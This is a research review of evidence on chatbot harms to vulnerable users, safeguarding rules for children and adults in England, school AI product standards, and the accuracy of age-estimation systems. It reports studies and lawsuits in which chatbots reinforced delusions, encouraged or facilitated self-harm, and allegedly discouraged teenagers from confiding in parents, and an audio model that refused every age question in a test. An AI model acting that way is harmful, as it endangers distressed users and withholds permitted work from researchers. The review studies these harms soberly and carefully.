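Nobody can know how either patient would have fared without the chatbot. People in a manic episode sleep little and talk a great deal, so thousands of messages could be a symptom of mania as well as a contributor to it. For these reasons, *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. It adds that "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis.

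Case reports can't establish a rate of harm, which requires counting everyone who used a chatbot as well as everyone who was harmed. Doctors also tend to publish the most striking cases. Researchers have been slow to fill this gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested models on simulated users.

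Experiments can at least show how a chatbot responds when someone expresses a delusion. In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, researchers gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Psychiatric News reported that all of them gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting. Together with the clinical records, these results make it likely that chatbots worsen some existing delusions. There is much less evidence that they often cause psychosis in people who were previously well.

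### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any hospital, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*).

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
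| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, having outside clinicians review them, and estimating how much of ChatGPT's real traffic matched the descriptions. The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the user figure includes only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

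In a population of a billion weekly users, these small percentages would mean that about 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI calls the percentages initial and warns that they may change significantly as its methods and users change.

These signs are so rare that false positives could make up much of the count, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. The system could also miss cases, since people may hide suicidal thoughts or describe them indirectly.

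Even a perfect count would measure distress among users, not harm done by ChatGPT. People think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of the users counted may have received good advice. To estimate harm, OpenAI would have to track what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI also gave no separate figures for teenagers.

### Suicidal crisis, eating disorders and neglected groups

Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. These are grave failures, but the messages came from a few people, mostly using a model that OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default. The Danish researchers also listed suicidal thoughts among the most common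 problems in their 38 cases. Neither study can show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

Eating disorders were also among the most common problems in the Danish records. An assistant that helps with any diet could plausibly make an eating disorder worse, because a request for a strict meal plan looks the same whether the user is an athlete or dangerously underweight. The clinical evidence so far consists of a few patients' notes, which are enough to justify a warning but too few to estimate the risk.

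Researchers have hardly studied how AI assistants affect adults with intellectual disability or dementia. Someone with dementia may not remember that the assistant was wrong yesterday, and someone with an intellectual disability may find it harder to spot a confident mistake. Both may also benefit from being able to repeat a question or hear an answer again as often as they need. At present these are only guesses. Searches of psychiatric records are unlikely to confirm or rule them out, because many of these adults live at home or in residential care and may never mention a chatbot to a psychiatrist.

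### Teenagers who depend on companion chatbots

Some teenagers write publicly about depending on a chatbot. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities on the discussion site Reddit. They kept 9,884 that matched search terms for subjects such as attachment, distress and overuse. They then used a language model to estimate whether each author was probably aged 13 to 17, with most weight given to a stated age, some to mentions of school, parents or exams, and little to slang. The final set contained quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors.

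In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of the model's "teenager" labels were correct, and it identified 74% of the teenage posts. It probably missed teenagers who never mention their age or school more often than those who do. Nobody verified the users' ages, so some of those counted as teenagers may have been adults.

Many posts described a chatbot as a comfort that was always available when parents or friends were not. Others described losing control. One user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack when they found the site down. Some felt guilty about pursuing a real relationship because the chatbot seemed hurt, even though they knew it was artificial.

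The study shows that such experiences exist and how teenagers describe them. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, and people with an unremarkable chatbot habit rarely post about it. It also can't show that chatbots caused the problems, since a lonely teenager may turn to a chatbot because friendships have already failed. Many of the accounts concern Character.AI, a service built around fictional characters, though some concern ChatGPT. Role-play and romance are central to companion services, so the results may apply less well to a teenager who mainly asks an assistant about homework.

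Surveys differ on how many teenagers seek emotional support from AI. Pew found that 12% of US teens did, and Moore and colleagues cite another American survey that found 13%. Aquilina cites a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support. Differences in country, date and wording could account for much of the gap. None of the surveys shows how many of these teenagers were better or worse off afterwards.

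### Loneliness, dependence and the randomised trials

Surveys do not show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. A randomised trial can distinguish between these explanations because it assigns chatbot use at random, so the groups are similar at the start.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. That group also reported more in-person contact and felt better supported by others, but their general mood and wellbeing did not change significantly.

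Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. The result suggests that an assistant can replace contact with other people without acting as a friend, as when someone asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap instead of phoning their brother. In written comments, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

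The participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel more sociable without AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, but only 442 people answered that survey, including 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, dropout could account for part of the lasting effect. The trial also recruited regular users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

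*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or human relationships. This result is compatible with the larger trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up ChatGPT. With about 90 people in each group, the smaller trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one that trial found. Three weeks with a new companion may also matter less than a habit built up over years. In the larger trial, people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, but heavier daily users did not benefit more than lighter users.

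Longer studies are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Chatbot use may have displaced time with people, or people who were unhappy or isolated for other reasons may have turned to chatbots more. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing together at the second survey.

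Emotional dependence is a narrower and more serious problem than spending less time with friends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as involving intense need and craving, self-deception and persistent negative feelings, and says its indicators are associated with heavy use. Neither trial was designed for people in that condition. They make it plausible that many ordinary users spend slightly less time with friends, but the evidence on severe dependence still comes mainly from personal accounts and OpenAI's estimates.

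### Dangerous information and delayed help

Showing that a chatbot gave dangerous information is easier than showing that the information injured someone. A tester can ask for unsafe advice and record the reply, but linking the reply to an injury requires knowing whether a real person acted on it and whether they would have found the same advice elsewhere. A search engine can also return dangerous material, but an assistant can tailor its answer to the person's circumstances and present it in a sympathetic tone. Shah and Morrin's patient received advice that contradicted his doctors' while he was too ill to judge it well.

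Delay in seeking help is harder still to document, because researchers would need to know when the person would otherwise have sought it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who improved little after six weeks of medication. He grew more secretive and began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have competed with his treatment, but secrecy and withdrawal are also symptoms of his illness.

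One Reddit user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study valued being able to ask a chatbot for support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Such access could delay a needed visit to a doctor or help someone through a bad night before an appointment. A useful study would compare how long chatbot users and similar non-users wait after their first symptoms before first contacting a professional.

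### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that a chatbot can improve mental health comes from a randomised trial, cited by Moore and colleagues, of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used it had a significantly greater reduction in symptoms than those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because any regular attention may help, and the result doesn't carry over to a general-purpose assistant that wasn't designed or tested as a treatment.

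General-purpose assistants may also help some people. Some patients in the Danish records used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Teenagers on Reddit described practising difficult conversations, and one gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. Some objected to age restrictions that had removed a tool they used to cope. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, remains sceptical of replacing therapists with chatbots and wants trials as rigorous as those for other treatments. That standard is reasonable for claims of benefit, though most claims of harm would not meet it either.

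### The lawsuits

The best-known private lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against the company, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to dependency, delusions and suicide.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents,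 authorities or friends. If true, that would be a direct example of delayed help. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

The complaints cover three of the four routes to harm, and only Arizona's allegation comes close to the fourth, the displacement of other people. They give one side's account. Lawyers choose the most damaging conversations, and no court has tested them yet. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, so much may depend on whether OpenAI misled the public about safety, which is a different question from whether ChatGPT caused a particular injury. The cases could still produce useful evidence if they force OpenAI to disclose internal records.

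OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, and that it will keep improving them. It added that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are a fair answer to any suggestion that most teenagers are hooked, but not to the states' main allegation, which concerns a vulnerable minority whose long conversations would barely affect the average.

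## What safeguarding practice in schools and social care requires

Teachers, nurses and social workers have long dealt with disclosures, and their professions have detailed rules for responding. For schools in England, the main text is the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026). In it, "must" marks a legal requirement, and "should" marks advice that a school follows unless it has a good reason not to. Most of the rules about talking to a child use "should".

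### When a child starts to talk

Children seldom tell a teacher outright that someone is abusing them. Some do not recognise what is happening as harmful, and others are embarrassed or under threat. A child may signal distress through behaviour and hope that an adult notices, or a friend may mention something. Staff should therefore act on a concern immediately, without waiting for the child to tell them.

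The department's most detailed advice on talking with the child concerns sexual violence and harassment between children, but most of it would suit any disclosure. The adult listens carefully, reflects back what the child has said in the child's own words, and avoids judging. Questions should be open, such as what happened, where and when. Staff should ask "How did you get that bruise?" rather than the leading question "Did your uncle do that?", which suggests a culprit. They may still ask directly whether someone has harmed the child, and how.

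The adult should never promise to keep the disclosure secret, because they will very probably have to pass it on. They should explain to the child who will hear about it and what will happen next, and tell only the people who need to know. They should also reassure the child that they take the matter seriously and that the child has not caused a problem by speaking. A first account may cover only part of the abuse, and trauma can affect memory, so gaps are a poor reason to dismiss it.

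Ideally the adult writes the account down after the conversation, so they can give the child their full attention. The record should contain only what the child said, without interpretation, because social workers or a criminal court may later rely on it. The school's wider file on the child can include professional opinions, but staff should keep these separate from what they observed.

### The safeguarding lead and the duty to report

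The teacher then tells the designated safeguarding lead, a senior colleague with the training and authority to decide what to do. The lead can arrange support in school, start an early help assessment for the family, or refer the child to the council's children's social care service. If a crime may have occurred, the lead may also call the police. A teacher who cannot reach the lead should not wait, and can go to another senior colleague or ask social care for advice.

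Having one lead helps because no single adult is likely to know everything relevant. A maths teacher may have noticed that a girl is always tired, while office staff know about her absences and a colleague remembers a similar worry about her brother. The lead can put these together. Within one working day of a referral, a social worker should decide what kind of response the child needs. The school should follow up with the council if it hears nothing, and press the matter again if the child's situation does not improve.

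The safeguarding lead should consider a child's wishes but may make a referral the child does not want, and should then explain the decision and offer support. Data protection law allows staff to share information without consent where necessary to safeguard a child. Schools generally tell parents about a referral unless doing so would put the child at additional risk.

In February 2026, England had no general statutory duty to report child abuse, according to Family Law's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward* (2026), although teachers already had a duty to report female genital mutilation to the police. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a new duty for people who work or volunteer with children, including teachers, health professionals and sports coaches. They will have to report child sexual abuse to the police or the council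 if they witness it or if a child or perpetrator tells them about it. Seeing or hearing the abuse in images, videos or audio recordings also triggers the duty, according to *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), a guide from the children's charity NSPCC.

One report per incident is enough, so a teacher can still go through the safeguarding lead. Someone who fails to report may lose the right to work with children but will not face prosecution, because ministers feared that criminal penalties would drive volunteers away. Deliberately obstructing a report will carry up to seven years in prison. The duty to report has not started yet. *Offences against Children* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, gives a start date at least 12 months after the Act became law on 29 April 2026.

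The United States has relied on legal duties for much longer. Every state requires certain professionals, including teachers, to report suspected abuse, and some states require all adults to do so. Reasonable suspicion is usually sufficient, so a pattern of bruises can be enough even if the child has said nothing. In many states teachers must contact the authorities themselves, and telling the head teacher is not enough. Failure to report is usually a crime. The American system makes it harder for a colleague to talk a worried teacher out of reporting, but it also gives child protection agencies more weak reports to sort through.

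### Why the rules differ for adults

Section 42 of the *Care Act 2014* covers only adults whose care needs leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse or neglect. The council needs only reasonable cause for suspicion to make whatever enquiries it thinks necessary to decide whether action is needed and who should take it. Abuse under the Act includes fraud, theft and pressure over money.

In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also requires staff to assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Capacity means the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises, and an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks it. A woman with dementia may be unable to manage the sale of her house but able to decide whether her son should know about a bruise. SCIE (2015) expects everyone who works with adults with care needs to be able to assess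 whether a person can make a decision about risk, safety or sharing information.

If a person can make the decision themselves, staff normally need their consent to act. Gloucestershire County Council's *Capacity and consent* says that, in general, nobody should act on an adult's behalf without it. The Cumberland Safeguarding Adults Board (2024) encourages staff to work with family, friends and carers, but only if the individual consents to sharing information. It also warns that staff often overestimate the risks of sharing information and should consider the risks of not sharing it as well.

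Camden Council's *Safeguarding adults at risk* lists exceptions in which its staff report and share concerns, including when the adult lacks capacity, seems to be under someone's control, or is at risk of significant harm, and when staff suspect a crime. A council's duty to make enquiries under section 42 also does not depend on the adult's agreement, although the adult can still refuse a great deal of help.

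Suppose a 40-year-old man with a mild learning disability tells his support worker that his sister keeps his benefit money, and asks the worker not to tell anyone. The worker would first consider whether he understands the choice and whether his sister is pressuring him. If a 12-year-old made the same request, the safeguarding lead could refer the case anyway. The difference reflects how protection from abuse can conflict with control over one's own daily life. The *Care and Support Statutory Guidance* for councils includes both in its definition of wellbeing.

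An assistant that alerted a relative whenever an adult seemed to be in trouble would be treating that adult like a child, and the relative might be the person causing the harm. An assistant also has little basis for judging someone's capacity to make decisions from a few typed messages. Offering information and asking whether the person would like help contacting someone is closer to ordinary practice with adults.

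### Standards for AI products in schools

England also has guidance on how AI products for schools should handle some of these situations. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January 2026, covers topics ranging from passwords to emotional dependence. The requirements on filtering, monitoring and children's development apply mainly to products that pupils use.

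Filtering should reliably block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages, in images and when a pupil misspells a word. It should take account of the pupil's age and needs, and work on the pupil's own phone if they log in through a school account. When the product blocks something, it should explain why in language suited to the pupil's age. Monitoring means the product records prompts and replies, and alerts a local supervisor when a pupil seeks harmful material.

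The product should also alert supervisors to disclosures that may indicate a safeguarding problem. The school must therefore enter its safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and the supplier must confirm them before switching the product on. High-risk alerts should reach the lead within an agreed time.

In January 2026 the department added four standards:

- **Cognitive development.** The product should give hints before answers and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers when pupils hand their thinking over to it.
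- **Emotional and social development.** The product should not present itself as a person or try to form a relationship with the pupil. It should avoid "I think", set time limits, and notify the safeguarding lead of repeated disclosures or signs of dependence.
- **Mental health.** The product should look for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, statements that nobody will help, or a jump in night-time use. Depending on the signs, it should offer sources of support or alert the lead, and it should always direct the pupil to human help.
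- **Manipulation.** Flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt and features meant to prolong use are all unacceptable. This standard also covers products for teachers.

Some of these provisions fit awkwardly with safeguarding practice. Under the standards, products should not prompt pupils to talk about personal or emotionally sensitive matters, whereas a teacher who hears a worrying hint should follow it up. Replies to a distressed pupil should be "non-validating", which is sensible if the pupil is expressing a delusion or hopelessness. But a developer who applied this literally to a disclosure might produce a cold reply when a teacher would offer reassurance. When a pupil reaches a hard time limit, the product should end the session and lock the pupil out until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit, but the standards contain no automatic exception for a pupil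 who is in the middle of a disclosure.

The signs of distress also vary in strength. A mention of suicide deserves attention, but a jump in night-time use may only mean that exams are coming. If a product sends every weak sign to the safeguarding lead, the lead may start to skim the alerts. The department sets no required accuracy for these alerts, so two suppliers could both claim to meet the standard even if one's product misses far more pupils in distress than the other's.

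The standards are aimed mainly at companies that supply schools and colleges, but schools can also use them when choosing products. They are guidance, although many refer to binding laws, such as data protection law. *Schools* (Bailey, 2026), an education minister's written answer to Parliament, describes them as setting "clear expectations". A supplier that builds a tutor on another company's language model is responsible for assuring schools that the model meets the relevant standards. The standards do not cover a pupil's use of an ordinary chatbot at home.

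SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), a summary by an online safety charity, notes that schools must now have their filtering and monitoring reviewed at least once every academic year, with a senior leader in charge. The Department for Education's list of online risks also now includes harmful interaction with AI applications that imitate other users.

UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, is for a wider audience of governments and businesses everywhere. It sets out ten requirements for AI that respects children's rights, including safety, privacy, fairness and support for children's development. It is not binding, and its requirements are much more general than the English standards. A developer could use it to decide whether a product is suitable for children, but would need more specific guidance to decide what the product should do when a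 child discloses abuse.

### How good is the evidence for these rules?

The best-supported rule is to avoid leading questions. In an experiment by Michelle Leichtman and Stephen Ceci (1995), a stranger called Sam Stone paid a short, uneventful visit to a nursery. Over the following weeks, interviewers repeatedly suggested to some of the children, aged 3 to 6, that he had torn a book and dirtied a teddy bear. Many of them later described him doing so, while children who had heard only neutral questions rarely did. Preschoolers are more suggestible than 12-year-olds, but leading questions can distort older children's accounts too. Software can probably learn to ask better questions. In the staged-event experiment described earlier, children recalled more accurately after a language model had supplied the opening questions.

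Research also supports acting before a child discloses abuse. In a 2005 review, Kamala London and colleagues found that only about a third of adults who reported sexual abuse in childhood had told anyone at the time. Adults may misremember whom they told decades earlier, but waiting for a disclosure would look safe only if the true figure were much higher.

The rule against promising secrecy is based more on reasoning than on experiments. An adult who promises to keep a secret and then reports it has deceived a child whose trust someone else may already have betrayed. The department also warns that a poor first response may discourage a child from saying more, which is plausible but hard to test ethically.

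The evidence for the safeguarding lead's role and for keeping good records comes largely from reviews of cases in which a child was seriously harmed. The department's examples of poor practice include missing early signs, sharing information too slowly and failing to challenge colleagues who do nothing. Reviewers can establish how a particular case went wrong, but not how often the same mistakes occur without serious harm, because nobody reviews those cases as closely.

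The evidence on mandatory reporting is stronger. Western Australia introduced a duty to report child sexual abuse in 2009, and Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the years before and after in a 2016 study. Reports from the professions under the new duty more than tripled, and the number of cases that investigators substantiated roughly doubled. The law probably helped the authorities find abused children they would otherwise have missed, though other changes during the same period, such as greater public awareness, may account for part of the increase. The law also produced many more unsubstantiated reports, which take up investigators' time and can distress families. Finding more cases does not show that the children were safer afterwards, because that depends on what social services did next.

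In England, the argument for the new duty to report came from the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse. Over seven years, the inquiry heard from many victims who had told a responsible adult about their abuse, only for that adult not to inform the authorities, often to protect an institution's reputation. Their testimony shows that voluntary reporting failed in serious cases, but it doesn't show how much a legal duty would have helped.

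Strict filtering can also leave pupils less prepared to stay safe online. The schools inspectorate, Ofsted, reported in 2010 that pupils in schools with "managed" filtering, which gave them some freedom to use the internet under guidance, knew more about staying safe online than those in schools with "locked down" systems. SWGfL's *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) quotes Ofsted's explanation that pupils behind strict filters lacked opportunities to learn "how to assess and manage risk for themselves".

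Ofsted's finding is observational, and schools that chose managed systems may also have taught online safety better. The finding is also 16 years old and concerns websites. A pupil can learn to recognise a dubious website by looking at several, but a chatbot may give one pupil a convincing wrong answer that no teacher sees. Still, Ofsted's explanation would apply to AI. If a school blocks every assistant, its pupils will probably learn to use one at home, with no teacher to ask. The department warns schools more generally against "over blocking" that unreasonably restricts what they can teach.

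### A 12-year-old and a homework assistant

Suppose a 12-year-old girl is doing fractions with an assistant on a Sunday evening. She types that she can't concentrate because her arm hurts, then adds that her stepfather gets angry when she makes mistakes. She has not said that he hurt her. A teacher who heard this should follow it up, and an assistant can take some of the same steps. How many it can take depends partly on whether she is using a consumer product or one her school has set up under the department's standards.

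| Step | Consumer assistant | School product meeting the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Listen and ask open questions | Can do this | Can respond, but should not draw out personal disclosures |
| Promise no secrecy | Can do this, but may not know who will see the chat | Can tell her that the school's safeguarding lead may see it |
| Record her words | Saves the exact text, perhaps where her family can read it | Logs the exact text for authorised staff |
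| Tell the safeguarding lead | Usually has no lead to tell | Sends an alert |
| Decide on referral and follow up | Cannot do this | Leaves this to the lead |

The assistant's first reply can follow a teacher's practice closely. It can pause the work on fractions, say that it is sorry her arm hurts, and ask what happened. It should not ask whether her stepfather hit her, because she has not said so. If she says that someone hurt her, it can tell her that this is not her fault, ask whether she is safe now, and direct her to emergency services if she is in danger. Because the standards discourage personal conversation, a school product would tend to ask less and hand over to a person sooner. That is reasonable if an alert reaches someone, but an assistant with nobody to alert has more reason to ask what happened, because its advice depends on the answer.

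If a child asks a teacher to keep a disclosure secret, the teacher would explain that the safeguarding lead has to know. The same answer from a consumer AI assistant might be false, since the message may go no further than a server. A promise of secrecy could also be false, because the company's staff might review the conversation or an alert might go to a parent. The assistant should describe what will happen to the message, so its developer has to give it accurate information about how the product handles disclosures.

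Unlike a teacher's notes, the saved conversation preserves her exact words. But at 12 she may well be using an adult's account or a shared tablet, and her stepfather could then open the history and read what she wrote. Schools keep child protection files secure for this reason.

The assistant also lacks local information, such as whether she fell off her bike on Saturday, whether a teacher has already raised a concern, and whether she can safely tell her mother. It may not have information about which council covers her home. The safeguarding lead could find out most of this on Monday morning with a few conversations. A school product can pass her words to the lead, but the lead still has to supply the context. This help may be slow to arrive, since the lead is expected to be available only during school hours in term time, and schools make their own arrangements for evenings and holidays.

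The assistant has no duty to report either. England's new law will apply to people who work with children in certain roles, not to software, and will cover only sexual abuse. A teacher who suspected that the girl's stepfather was hitting her would still follow the department's guidance and tell the lead, who should refer the girl immediately if she was suffering or likely to suffer harm. If the consumer assistant's developer has arranged no route to a person who can act, the assistant can only encourage her to tell a teacher she trusts or contact Childline, a British helpline for children, so she would have to find the courage to tell someone again.

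## How systems work out a user's age, and how often they err

A developer can give a 12-year-old the protections meant for her age only if it has some evidence that she is 12. The evidence can come from her own claim, an official document, or her face, voice, habits, messages or phone. *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis, now in public draft* (McConvey, 2026) describes a draft international standard for comparing systems that verify age from a record, estimate it from the body or infer it from other facts.

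| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed date of birth | The age the user claims | Very low |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie | A date of birth | High, because it ties the account to a legal identity |
| Face | A selfie | An estimated age | A facial image, though no name |
| Voice | A few seconds of speech | An estimated age, or yes or no | A recording that may identify the speaker |
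| Account behaviour | Hours of use, age of the account, topics | A judgement that the user is probably under or over 18 | Continuing analysis of habits |
| Conversation text | The user's messages | The same judgement, sometimes with reasons | Analysis of private remarks |
| Device or app store | The age already on the phone or store account | An age band | Low for each app, though the store holds the birth date |

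### Declared ages and documents

Self-declaration works for people who answer truthfully. ChatGPT automatically gives its teen version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The error rate depends on how many minors overstate their age. In 2022 Ofcom found that about a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had one that listed an adult age. The rate for chatbot accounts may differ, but many under-13s already use chatbots, which suggests that a stated minimum age has a limited effect.

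Apple and Google began offering age signals to app developers in 2025. An app requests the user's age band, such as 13 to 15, from the phone or app store without receiving the exact birth date. On a child's account, the age often comes from the parent who set up the phone, which makes it more reliable than the child's own claim. On an adult's account, the signal describes the account holder even when a child is using the phone. This is a serious weakness because many younger children use AI on a shared family device.

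An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so it can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. The checking company can still misread the document or wrongly decide that the selfie doesn't match its photo, and some adults have no valid document. OpenAI uses a company called Persona for these checks. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. Quick deletion matters because these images are valuable to thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

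### Estimating age from a face

NIST, the US government's standards agency, runs a continuing test of software that estimates age from photographs. It reports the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. In 2014 the best program's error was 4.3 years. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that by October 2024 the leader's error had fallen to about 2.75 years on two sets of photographs. At that level of accuracy, an estimate of 20 for a 17-year-old would still be an ordinary mistake.

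Developers can allow for errors in age estimates by setting a "challenge age" above the legal one, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof that they are 18. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) defines a false positive in NIST's Challenge-25 test as a person aged 14 to 17 whom the software judges to be over 25. The lowest false positive rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). So even with a seven-year margin, the best program would mistake roughly one in 60 of these teens for adults. The margin also means that most people aged 18 to 24 have to prove their age some other way.

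Systems can also make the opposite mistake and judge an adult too young. One new program misjudged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men this way, the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded. Errors also vary with ethnic background, although the gaps are narrowing. One developer's latest program reduced its mean error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

These results are for leading programs on mostly official photographs, including visa, border and police pictures. Results may be worse for a selfie taken in a dim bedroom. The 1.7% also combines 14-year-olds with 17-year-olds, who are harder to distinguish from adults. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of programs changes with the ages that matter most, the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the threshold. A developer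 therefore needs results for its own users and cut-off, not just a high overall ranking.

### Estimating age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to assistants rather than type. Researchers have built software that sorts children's voices into age groups fairly accurately, but a developer might prefer to ask the language model already processing the audio to estimate the speaker's age. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues tested this approach in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026).

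The researchers used two collections of American English recordings. One had clips of about six seconds from 28 children aged 5 to 10. The other was recorded in classrooms, and the researchers chose 250 children from it, aged roughly 8 to 11, using clips of about 30 seconds and six-second extracts from them. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and two successive OpenAI audio models. For each clip, they asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, repeating each question three times.

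Every child was under 13, so every "yes" to the over-13 question was wrong. The table shows these wrong answers as a share of all usable answers.

| Recordings | Gemini | Nemotron | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5 to 10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | 23.8% | No usable answers |
| Ages 5 to 10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | 39.5% | No usable answers |
| Ages 5 to 10, nine sound conditions | 6.1% | 17.4% | No usable answers |
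| Ages 8 to 11, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Ages 8 to 11, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 29.7% | 42.5% |

GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the lowest error rate, 2.5% on longer clips, and the highest, 42.5% on shorter clips of the same children. No regulation or earlier study specified an acceptable error rate, so Stewart and colleagues set their own limit of 5%. Three of the 12 combinations with usable data met it. For the over-18 question, they set a limit of 1% because every child was at least seven years under 18. Ten of the 12 combinations exceeded that limit.

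The models picked up some information about age. Gemini's estimates tended to rise with the children's true ages. But its average error on the scripted clips was 1.5 years, and guessing 7 for every child would have reduced that to 1.1 years.

Two of the models, Gemini and GPT-4o, judged age much less accurately from transcripts than from audio. Given only transcripts of the 30-second clips, each judged speakers to be over 13 in more than half of its answers. Many voice products still convert speech to text before passing it to a language model, and this conversion discards the pitch and timing that helped here.

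The study contained no teenagers or adults, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored perfectly. It also tested no purpose-built voice software, so it can't show whether six seconds is too short for any method or whether language models are unusually bad at the task. A real product might combine a voice estimate with account history or an identity check.

### Failures that produced no warning

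Stewart and colleagues also found three faults that could have disabled a real age check without anyone noticing. One was in the software that packaged recordings for Gemini, which encoded each file twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters instead of sound. Gemini still gave confident estimates for 70 of 84 scripted clips, and described the resonant voices of mature adults. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. With the software corrected, its estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7. The researchers had spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise, but every test had used the same faulty software.

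Another fault arose in May 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused to answer the over-13 question on all 924 attempts, and it refused the over-18 question every time too. It never estimated an age when asked for one, and any reply it gave was a request for the clip the researchers had already sent. They could not rule out that the audio had failed to reach the model. A company that had tested its age check on the old model could no longer rely on the result.

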